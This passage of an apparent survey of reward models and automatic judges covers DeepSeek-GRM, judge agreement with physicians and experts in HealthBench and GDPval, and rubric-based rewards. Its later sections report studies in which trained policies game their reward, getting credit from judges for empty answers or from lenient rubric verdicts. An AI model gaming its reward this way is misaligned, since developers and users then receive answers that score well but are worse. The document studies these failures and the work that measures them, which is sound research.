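Some critiques are bad, so Liu and colleagues trained a second, "meta" reward model to discard them. This scalar model takes the prompt, the answers and one critique, and estimates whether the critique's scores rank the right answer first. By default, only the higher-rated half of the critiques count. If the meta model rejected the third sample above, A would win by 15 to 13.

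Liu and colleagues published an example with two short programs for a number sequence, of which only the second was correct. One critique found a fault in both programs and scored them 8 and 8. Two others identified the real error and gave 5 and 9, and 7 and 10. Added together, the scores were 20 and 27, which favoured the correct program. The meta model scored the mistaken critique at −15.8 and the sound ones at 1.3 and 1.7.

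### How accurate it was

Liu and colleagues averaged scores across four benchmarks, counting the two parts of PPE separately. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety. One part of PPE uses crowdsourced human preferences, and the other pairs correct with incorrect answers to checkable questions. RMB tests helpfulness and harmlessness. The scalar baseline below has the same base model as DeepSeek-GRM and was trained on the same preference data, except for the single-answer items.

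| Model | RewardBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar baseline | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 67.1 | 57.6 | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one random sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one greedy pass | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
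| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes and meta model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

A greedy pass always takes the most probable next word. Voting needs varied judgements, so it uses random sampling, which makes each single judgement worse. Liu and colleagues report that 32 votes add 3.1 points over a single random sample. Compared with the greedy pass, which a developer would otherwise run, voting adds 1.1 points and requires 32 times as many critiques. The meta model adds another 1.8 points. The final score of 72.8 beats GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o's is a previously published score, obtained without 32 votes or a meta model.

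They also report that, with 32 votes, the 27-billion-parameter model scored about the same on RewardBench as a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM (88.5 against 88.4). The comparison gives voting an advantage, because the larger model was trained on less data and, for lack of resources, without reinforcement learning.

The correctness column matters most for a model that is supposed to score answers without a key. Each item has two answers, so guessing gives 50%. DeepSeek-GRM scored 59.8% in one pass and 63.2% with everything switched on, against 66.7% for the scalar baseline. On code it scored 50.1%, no better than guessing, while the scalar baseline scored 68.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models learn hidden features of right and wrong solutions, while a generative model has to find the error by reasoning and often can't. When they put the correct answer in the prompt, DeepSeek-GRM's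 accuracy rose to 91.6%. On a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 55.6% to 99.8%. So the model is very good at comparing an answer with a reference but poor at identifying the right answer without one, and nobody has a reference for the biologist's plan.

The meta model complicates the comparison between the two designs because it is itself scalar and probably accounts for much of the improvement on correctness. When it kept one of the 32 critiques instead of 16, accuracy on correctness rose to 65.2%, while accuracy on RMB fell from 70.3% to 65.2%.

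The scalar baseline generalized poorly. It picked the most harmless of several answers 33.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for DeepSeek-GRM. A developer training a policy on a mixture of tasks might well prefer a reward model that is mediocre everywhere to one that fails badly on safety.

Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against DeepSeek-GRM. They left its use inside online reinforcement learning to future work, and whether benchmark accuracy of this kind predicts training results is a separate matter that comes up with the expert benchmarks below. Cost was one obstacle, since a generative model is far slower than a scalar one of the same size. Running eight samples in parallel adds little delay but still takes eight times the computation. (DeepSeek's later V4 uses the policy as its own judge.)

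Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, try to reduce this computation by having the model produce several quick responses first. The model reasons at length only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of the benchmark items needed only the quick responses. The rule saves the most computation when the model is confident, even if its answer is wrong.

### General models as judges in 2026

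By early 2026 general-purpose models had overtaken the small specialised ones. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on five benchmarks: RMB, PPE, RM-Bench and two versions of RewardBench.

| Model | Kind | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | General model as judge | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General model as judge | 86.4 |
| Mix-GRM, 8 billion parameters | Generative | 79.4 |
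| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | Scalar | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 16 billion parameters | Generative | 65.2 |

The last row is a smaller model than the 27-billion-parameter one discussed so far. Zhang and colleagues measured its accuracy on RewardBench at 76.8%, while DeepSeek's own figure was 82.9%, so the test set-up evidently matters a good deal. But the general models lead by too much for the set-up to explain, which suggests that a judge's overall ability matters more than special training in judging. PPE remained the hardest benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 69.0% and Gemini 76.4%.

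Skywork-Reward, a small model with the older scalar design, scored higher than all but two of the small generative models in the comparison. Zhang and colleagues built both of those themselves: Mix-GRM and a plainer model trained on the same amount of data, which averaged 76.9%.

Research on Mix-GRM may also explain why DeepSeek-GRM has trouble judging correctness. Zhang and colleagues distinguish broad critiques, which judge an answer by many principles, from deep ones, in which the judge first solves the problem and then checks the answers against its own solution. DeepSeek-GRM's method produces mainly broad critiques. After fine-tuning, a version of Mix-GRM trained only on broad critiques scored 1.1 points higher than an ordinary generative model on preference tasks and 2.0 points lower on correctness tasks. A version trained only on deep critiques scored 2.3 points lower on preference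 and 0.6 points higher on correctness. Training on broad critiques for preference tasks and deep critiques for correctness tasks improved both scores.

The division became less clear after reinforcement learning. The deep version equalled the broad one on preference, at 71.0%, and beat it on correctness by 77.7% to 71.5%. The mixture was still the best, with 72.6% on preference and 78.7% on correctness. Solving the problem before judging seems to help more widely than the fine-tuning results implied, though it is hard to see what "solving" would mean for the daughter's question.

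Some answers depend on facts that a judge doesn't know. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on long answers about encyclopedia topics, science and medicine. A language model answered each question twice, once with a source document and once without, and the researchers counted the answer written with the document as better. GPT-4o picked that answer 54.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 58.3%. With tools for looking up evidence, they reached 62.8% and 63.2%. The researchers then trained a small model to decide which tools to call before giving a verdict, and it reached 91.3%.

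That last figure may overstate the model's ability to check answers, since the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs. The model may have learned to recognise answers written from a document, which is easier than checking them. The labels are also doubtful. On the medical questions, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with them only 33% of the time, while random guessing would score 50%. Either DeepSeek-V3.1 systematically prefers worse medical answers, or a fair number of the answers written without the document were better. Physicians could settle this by reading a sample, but the labels come from the procedure alone. On two outside benchmarks, the trained model averaged 78.5%, about the same as a rival trained on far more data.

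### Right choices and wrong reasons

A written critique helps a sceptical physician only if its points are correct and had something to do with the score.

Liu and colleagues' own results give reason for doubt on both counts. When the prompt revealed the better answer, the model sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks, and could still arrive at the expected scores. They also tested CLoud, a hybrid design that writes a critique and then outputs a number from a scalar layer. Its critiques changed a lot from one sample to the next while the number hardly moved, so a physician who read them would learn little about where the number came from. Eight votes improved CLoud's average by only 0.3 points.

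In another of their cases, a user complained that the live cryptocurrency prices in an earlier reply were wrong. In one answer, the assistant admitted that it had no access to live data and explained where to find it. In the other, the assistant apologised and supplied a new table of prices. DeepSeek-GRM scored the first answer higher, 7 to 5, and Liu and colleagues count this as a failure because the benchmark's label favours the second. Many readers would agree with DeepSeek-GRM's choice, but its critique credited the second answer with accurate live prices, which it could not check. Under the +1 and −1 rule, training on this item would have penalised the choice but not the error in the critique.

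Scalar models can also choose well for odd reasons, so good choices are weak evidence of sound judgment. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the input of mathematics reward models and found that the scores barely changed. Using a reward model to choose among 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four test sets from 64.4% to 66.5% with the question and to 66.1% without it. Most of the benefit came from judging whether a solution was internally consistent, regardless of the problem it was meant to solve. Swapping the numbers in the question did disturb the scores, so the models did not ignore the question when it was present. These were small models that wrote no critique, and the result may not carry over to generative ones.

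Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, published in October 2026, tackle the problem in training. They point out that a verdict between two answers is easy to get right by luck, so a reward for the verdict alone reinforces bad critiques along with good ones. Their remedy uses 12,000 comparisons for which people had written critiques, alongside 48,000 with only a preference label. A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a sound critique of a given pair should make. It then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. With m, u and e points of each kind, the critique's quality is

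2m / (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. The reward model gets this score, multiplied by a fixed weight, as a bonus only when its verdict is also correct, so a persuasive critique with the wrong verdict gets nothing.

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the critiques behind correct verdicts with human critiques. They called a critique unreliable if it agreed with at most half of the human's core arguments. Without the bonus, 25.8% of the correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 17.1% with it. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose only from 68.1% to 70.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of the change in the reasoning. The test critiques came from the same collection as the human critiques used in training, so the reduction may be smaller on other data. Agreement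 with a human critique shows that the points are sound, but they may not have produced the score. One could test whether they did by altering a critique and seeing if the score changes to match.

Li and colleagues also trained policies against their reward models, which DeepSeek had left for later. Each policy started from a small Qwen model and was trained for 100 steps. The three benchmarks were IFEval, which tests whether answers follow explicit instructions, and newer versions of the conversation benchmarks in the previous section.

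| Policy | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Reward model trained on verdicts only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
| Reward model trained on verdicts and critiques | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

With the verdict-only reward model, the policy did better on both conversation benchmarks and slightly worse at following instructions. One would expect this pattern from mild reward hacking, but a one-point drop could also be chance. The reward model with the critique bonus improved all three scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score also rose before it fell, and 100 steps may be too few to reach that decline.

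## Do automatic judges agree with experts? HealthBench and GDPval

Most of the benchmarks in the previous section take their labels from crowd workers, answer keys or other language models. A developer who wants to reward medical advice or a legal memo needs to know whether an automatic judge agrees with practising physicians or lawyers. The few projects that have made this comparison gave the judge different amounts of help. Some judges were given the correct answer, the HealthBench judge was given a physician's list of criteria, and the GDPval judge was given only the task and two pieces of work.

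### Judging with the correct answer at hand

*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 638,000 Chinese college exam questions with expert-written answers. The team removed the multiple-choice options and had a language model translate the questions into English. Their judge is given the question, the reference answer and the last line of a model's solution, and decides whether that line matches the reference. One question asks what kind of activity it is when students "bomb" each other with compliments, and the reference answer is "Self-awareness guidance". A good judge might accept the answer "guiding students to know themselves", which a program that compares text would reject.

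Human annotators checked 500 of these verdicts and agreed with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct 92.9% of the time and with GPT-4o 93.2% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since two graders who each mark 80% of answers correct at random will agree on 68% of them. Cohen's κ corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. It was 0.83 for both judges. A separate check on 100 answers gave 0.86 and 0.88. Agreement was lowest in the applied sciences, which include medicine, where κ was 0.73 and 0.77 on 98 answers.

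These figures are high, but the task is narrow. The reference answers average about four words, and the judge only has to decide whether two short phrases mean the same thing, not whether the reference is right. Another question quotes Laozi on the sage who knows the world without leaving his door, and the reference answer is that Laozi "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". A judge and an annotator can agree on whether an answer matches this reference even if a scholar of Daoism would reject the reading.

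Su and colleagues also used such judges as rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter judge on the verdicts of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained a policy using the probability the smaller judge gave to "correct" as the reward. The policy answered 31.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 24.2% for a policy rewarded by exact text matching. When they increased the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions in another experiment, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the judge and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with exact matching.

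However, the large Qwen model that graded the policy on the test had also taught the judge used to train the policy. On outside benchmarks, the judge's advantage over exact matching was only 1.0 points in mathematics and 2.3 points in general reasoning.

### Judging with a physician's criteria

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, uses rubrics because nobody can write a four-word reference answer for cases like the daughter whose father hit his head. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped build it, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each conversation has its own list of criteria, and Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* counts 48,562 unique criteria in total. Each criterion is worth between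 −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) cites one that gives 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and another that deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

The judge, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met. The answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a physician writes three criteria for the daughter's question: 10 points for urging immediate assessment, 4 for asking which blood thinner the father takes, and −9 for suggesting that he wait at home. A reply that urges assessment but doesn't ask about the drug scores 10/14, or 0.71. If the judge misreads one sentence and marks the last criterion as met, the score drops to 1/14, or 0.07.

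Percentage agreement can overstate how well a judge marks such criteria. In this invented example, a physician marks 80 of 100 criteria as met and 20 as not met, and three judges mark the same criteria.

| Judge | Both "met" | Both "not met" | Disagree | Agreement | F1 for "met" | F1 for "not met" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "met" | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.44 |
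| Reads the answers | 68 | 12 | 20 | 80% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Tosses a coin | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The F1 score for a label is 2a / (2a + d), where a is the number of criteria that both the judge and the physician gave that label and d is the number they disagree on. For the judge that reads the answers, the F1 score is 136/156 for "met" and 24/44 for "not met". Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two scores, so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. The judge that always answers "met" agrees with the physician 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is slightly lower than the coin's. Later medical benchmarks, including *LiveMedBench* (2026) and *ClinConsensus* (2026), have adopted macro-F1 from HealthBench.

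In 2026, Agnoli and colleagues repeated OpenAI's check of the judge before using it to grade Google's AI Overviews. On 3,000 random examples that physicians had graded, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.707 against the physicians, close to the 0.709 OpenAI reported. The physicians reached only 0.681 against each other. If the labels were as lopsided as those in the table, a macro-F1 of about 0.7 would mean disagreement on one criterion in five.

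The physicians' 60,896 grades in that check all concern 34 consensus criteria, which are general and recur in many conversations. Of the 41,180 criteria that Agnoli and colleagues used, 85% were written for a single conversation, like the one about warfarin. GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at judging these, because the published agreement figure doesn't cover them.

Physicians also disagree when they grade responses against criteria written for a particular case. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians independently grade the same model responses. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a κ of 0.51, far below the 0.83 between judges and annotators who had a reference answer, even though both physicians had the same written criteria.

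HealthBench is also a weak test of the judge's independence because the judge, GPT-4.1, graded its own responses. GPT-4.1 and o3 both outscored physicians' responses, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

OpenAI followed HealthBench in 2026 with *HealthBench Professional*, which covers tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as consulting on a patient's care or writing documentation. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three phases. This should remove criteria that only one physician would defend, but a model still has to apply the rubrics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI released the benchmark together with ChatGPT for Clinicians and claims that GPT-5.4 beats physicians on it even when they have unlimited time and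 web access.

### Judging professional work without a rubric

OpenAI's *GDPval*, published in October 2025, is closer to the biologist's research plan. It covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and journalism, in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished work, such as a spreadsheet, a legal document or a slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks.

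On these 220 tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with the human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. The experts may sometimes have guessed the source, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

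Such comparisons are too expensive for training, so Patwardhan and colleagues built a judge from GPT-5 that reads the request, the files and both pieces of work. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. The figures exclude 12 tasks that the judge couldn't handle reliably, for instance because they needed internet access.

The percentage has its own formula here. A grader gives 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. If H is the expert's score and A is the judge's, their agreement on one comparison is

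1 − |H − A|.

Agreement is scored as 0.5 when the expert prefers the model and the judge calls a tie, and as 0 when they choose opposite sides. The published figures are averages of these scores, not corrected for chance.

That matters because the models usually lost. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5% of the time, so a judge that always chose the professional's work, without examining either, would agree with the experts on about 87% of GPT-4o's comparisons, minus half the share of ties. Across the four OpenAI models whose win rates the paper lists (12.5%, 29.1%, 35.2% and 39.0%), this rule would average about 71% agreement before accounting for ties. That is as high as the agreement between two experts and higher than the judge's 65.7%. The comparison is rough because the judge's figure also covers models from other companies, some of which won more often, but it suggests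 that the raw percentage is weak evidence that the judge can recognise good work. Patwardhan and colleagues considered Cohen's κ less suitable because their scores include ties, although weighted versions of κ exist for ordered scores like these.

The judge does worse when the two pieces of work are close in quality, which is a better test of it. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. It was lower for capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that language models often favour their own responses. Poor judgement of close comparisons is a problem for training, where the judge has to compare many answers from one policy that may all be about equally good. OpenAI recommends human experts as the main graders and doesn't consider the judge a full substitute for them.

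Even the experts' preferences partly reflect presentation. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. When Patwardhan and colleagues added a prompt telling it to check its files for layout problems and other mistakes, its win rate among expert graders rose by 5 percentage points. A lawyer may reasonably mark down a badly formatted contract, but an automatic judge trained to match such preferences could learn to grade layout more than legal quality.

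### Why matching the experts does not prove a judge correct

GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians more than they agreed with each other, which can happen if a judge makes fewer mistakes than a physician. Suppose every criterion has a right verdict, and each physician finds it 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Two physicians then agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time. A judge that is always right agrees with a physician 80% of the time. A judge that agrees with a physician 70% of the time would be right on about 83% of the criteria, slightly more than the physician's 80%.

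The experts' own mistakes therefore limit what such a test can show. In this example, a judge could agree with one physician more than 80% of the time only by repeating some of that physician's mistakes. Once a judge agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other, their labels cannot show whether the remaining disagreements are its errors or theirs. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of the new ratings favored the model's work.

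The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. If the physicians and the judge all learned the same outdated advice, they will agree and be wrong. And sometimes there is no right verdict. Suppose 73% of physicians would send the father to hospital by ambulance and 27% would have his daughter drive him. Two random physicians agree 61% of the time, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with a random physician 73% of the time. The judge scores higher because it never takes the minority's side, even if the minority has a point.

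The Japanese adaptation shows that a judge can apply a rubric faithfully and still score an answer wrongly. Many HealthBench criteria are based on the health system of the place where they were written. A translated rubric may require a Brazilian or French emergency number, while a patient in Japan should dial 119. In one case about cough syrup, if only the drug's name had been replaced, the rubric would have penalised a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

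Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models with machine-translated rubrics and with a version that physicians had revised. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same (a rank correlation of 0.82), but the judge's verdict changed on 17.7% of the revised criteria, compared with 7.3% when it simply graded again. This may matter little for choosing the best model, because many of these errors cancel out over a thousand criteria. But reinforcement learning uses the score of each answer, so a policy trained on the translated rubrics could learn to give people in Japan the wrong emergency number.

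Some researchers have built better reference labels. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded 159 responses. Each physician was scored against the other two, and a fourth settled disagreements between those two. The judge passed if its macro-F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. The second condition is strange for a safety test, because a smaller sample widens the interval and so makes it easier for the judge to pass.

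### Turning open questions into multiple choice

One way to avoid judging free-form answers is to turn the task into a multiple-choice question. In *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) took about 20,000 prompts from preference datasets, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. They showed the policy both answers in random order and had it reason about which was better before choosing A or B. A program then gave a reward of 1 if the choice matched the label and 0 if it didn't. DeepSeek had trained its reward model on a similar exercise, but Zhang, Ding and colleagues trained the policy itself, hoping that learning to recognise good answers would help it write them.

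This prevents some kinds of reward hacking, such as padding and flattery, because the program reads only a letter. The results were promising for models that already reason at length before answering. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 37.5 after ordinary training with a reward model. Nearly half of that gain came from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 28.8 to 39.4. A smaller reasoning model gained 2.3 points, but a 14-billion-parameter model without such reasoning gained only 0.5 points and did worse on AlpacaEval 2.

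The extra preference labels alone don't seem to explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues at Baidu trained the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model directly on the pairs, it averaged only 33.8, about a point more than before training. But that run also lacked a part of the reward that the full method turned out to need. In early experiments with only multiple-choice questions, the policy's responses became very short. The team fixed this by adding some ordinary prompts scored by a reward model, with a weight of 0.1, so the method still uses a reward model, but in a smaller role.

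As with DeepSeek-GRM, the answer key is a set of old preference labels, including any flaws in them. If both replies to the daughter miss the danger, one of them still counts as right. The policy can be rewarded for writing an answer better than the two on offer only on the small share of ordinary prompts. The check is exact, but it tests whether the policy can predict a label. That is easier to verify than whether it gives good advice, and the two may not be the same.

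### Whether agreement predicts what happens in training

These agreement figures all come from answers that nobody had optimised against the judge, so they may not reflect the systematic errors that a policy learns to exploit. For instance, researchers have found that some judges give full credit to answers with no content.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (November 2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tried to predict before training which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit first. They chose mathematics problems with whole-number answers so that a program hidden from the policy could check whether an answer was correct. The policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, received its only reward from a judge that compared its answers with the reference answer. They used seven judges and 14 known patterns of empty answers.

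Their prediction rests on two measurements. One is how often the policy produces a pattern before training, and the other is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the product exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share showing the pattern × share of those accepted.

Each training step used 256 responses. A pattern that appears in 4% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time would be rewarded about 6.1 times per step. One that appears in only 0.3% of responses but fools the judge 90% of the time would be rewarded about 0.7 times. The model should therefore learn the first pattern sooner, even though the judge is worse at catching the second.

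Small models rarely produce such empty answers on their own. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 in 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned the policy on data that contained different amounts of the patterns. This also let them vary how common each pattern was without changing the judge. They then did 36 training runs of 300 steps each, including three without added patterns, and the policy exploited the judge in 12 of them. This table compares exposure with simpler predictors.

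| Predictor | Named the first exploited pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| How often the judge accepts the pattern | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces it | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot distinguish patterns | 0.379 |

AUROC, calculated here over the 24 runs with the four main judges, is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one. Ordinary accuracy scored below 0.5, the value for guessing, because the policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges. They exploited one judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited the model it was fine-tuned from, which had an accuracy of 0.933, in only one. Four judges are too few to show that accuracy makes a judge easier to exploit, but a developer could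 still pick the judge with the better benchmark score and get the worse training run.

Exposure also predicted well in new tests. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues added only two patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler predictors, and recorded their forecasts in advance. All six forecasts were correct about both the pattern and the period of training. In another four runs they blocked one pattern with a rule, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of them. When they blocked the pattern that had been exploited first in an earlier run, the policy exploited another one instead, and the first exploitation came only 10 or 20 steps later.

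Exploitation in the main runs occurred only on hard problems, and GRPO's reward normalisation explains much of this. If the judge accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets a normalised reward of about 2.5, compared with about 0.7 for each accepted answer when it accepts five. On hard problems, an empty answer that the judge wrongly accepts is often the only one rewarded, so it changes the policy far more than it would on easier problems. Open-ended tasks with demanding criteria might carry the same risk, since few honest answers would score well, but this experiment included no such tasks.

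Some judges were resistant to these patterns. The smallest, a half-billion-parameter model built for checking answers, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of the problems, and no policy exploited it. So a model can serve as a judge without having these particular flaws.

The form of a judge's score can matter as much as its verdict. When Su and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge without training it for the task, one policy's accuracy fell from 15.0% to 10.9%, and that of another policy, trained with a different algorithm, fell to 0.3%. They suggest that small models often give correct answers too low a probability, even where their yes-or-no verdicts might be right. A test that counted only the verdicts would miss this problem. The fall to 0.3% is also consistent with reward hacking.

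The forecasts come from a single small policy, on mathematics, with patterns that the researchers had added themselves. They also predict only the first exploited flaw, and in some runs a different pattern took over later. For open-ended tasks, the larger obstacle is auditing the judge. Lyu and colleagues could measure how often a judge wrongly accepts an answer because an empty answer to a mathematics problem is obviously wrong. A flawed reply to the daughter would more likely be fluent, reassuring and mistaken about the urgency. Physicians would have to identify such replies before anyone could measure how often a judge accepts them, and the policy may hardly ever write the most dangerous kinds before training begins.

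## Rubrics as rewards: the Scale AI experiments of 2026

HealthBench uses rubrics to test finished models. Developers can also use rubrics during training, so that each answer's reward is the sum of small checks that a physician could read and dispute. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, published a method for doing this in 2025. In 2026 its researchers studied what policies learn from the method and found two ways for a rubric score to rise while the answers get worse.

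### A checklist for every prompt

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Having physicians write that many rubrics would cost too much, so a language model other than the policy wrote them. Given a prompt and a reference answer, it wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers per prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them against the rubric.

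The team tried two ways of turning the rubric into a number. In one, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program combines the marks using the criteria's weights. In the other, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked better, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, over a judge that scores from 1 to 10 without a rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded HealthBench, so the gain there partly measures how well the policy learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more trustworthy because that test has an answer key.

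A further experiment compared sources of reward. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

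Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' when the model had a reference answer to work from. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than giving the judge a reference answer and no rubric. That is a problem for tasks like the biologist's plan, which have no reference answer.

Some of the model-written rubrics are also odd. One chemistry rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word comes from the question and is presumably a garbled "emulsifiers". A policy could earn that credit by confidently inventing an explanation, but would probably lose it by asking what the word meant.

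### How the reward adds up

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general formula for adding up separate verdicts. Desired criteria have positive weights and faults have negative ones. The verdict g is 1 if the judge finds that a criterion holds and 0 if not. Then

reward = (sum of w·g over desired criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over faults) / sum of all |w|.

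Suppose the rubric for the daughter's question has four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Urges immediate assessment | +5 |
| Explains how the father's blood thinner affects the risk | +3 |
| Lists warning signs | +2 |
| Suggests waiting at home | −4 |

A reply scores (5 + 2 + 4)/14, or 0.79, if it urges assessment, lists the warning signs and doesn't suggest waiting. If the policy adds the words "blood thinners can matter here", which explain nothing, a lenient judge may still credit the second criterion and raise the score to 14/14, or 1.0. If the policy also recommends aspirin for the headache, which could make bleeding worse, the score stays at 1.0 because the rubric has no criterion about aspirin.

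(HealthBench divides by the positive points alone and would give the first reply 7/10. For any one prompt, the two scales differ only by a fixed shift and stretch, which GRPO's normalisation removes.)

The judge mistakenly gives credit for the empty remark about blood thinners. But even a perfect judge would not penalize the aspirin, because the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment, published in May 2026, to measure these two failures separately.

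### When the judge is wrong

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection of model-written rubrics, and contained only positive weights. For each set of prompts, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

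A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the policy's answers to test prompts against the same rubrics, but its verdicts were not used in training. The training judge's score and the panel's score used the same prompts, answers, rubrics and formula, so any difference between them comes from the judges.

To track this difference, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and identified the criteria that the training judge credited at the later checkpoint but not at the earlier one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel models reject. If a policy gains new credit worth 10 points and the panel unanimously rejects 4 of them, the rate is 40%. Credit that even one panel model accepts does not count as exploitation, so they treat the rate as a lower bound.

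The table compares the exploitation rate with two measures of the judge's accuracy on the policy's answers before training.

| Judge and prompts | Agreement with the panel (%) | Criteria wrongly credited (%) | Exploitation rate during training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 82.9 | 10.3 | 39 → 65 |
| Weak, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 63 → 75 |
| Strong, medical | 92.1 | 4.8 | 15–21, no upward trend |
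| Strong, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 19–28, no upward trend |

Before training, the strong judge wrongly credited about one criterion in twenty, but the panel rejected between a seventh and a quarter of the new credit that judge gave during training. Errors in the policy's favour make up a much larger share of the credit added by training than of all verdicts. With the weak judge, most of the new medical credit was false by the end of training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern on the medical prompts, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points.

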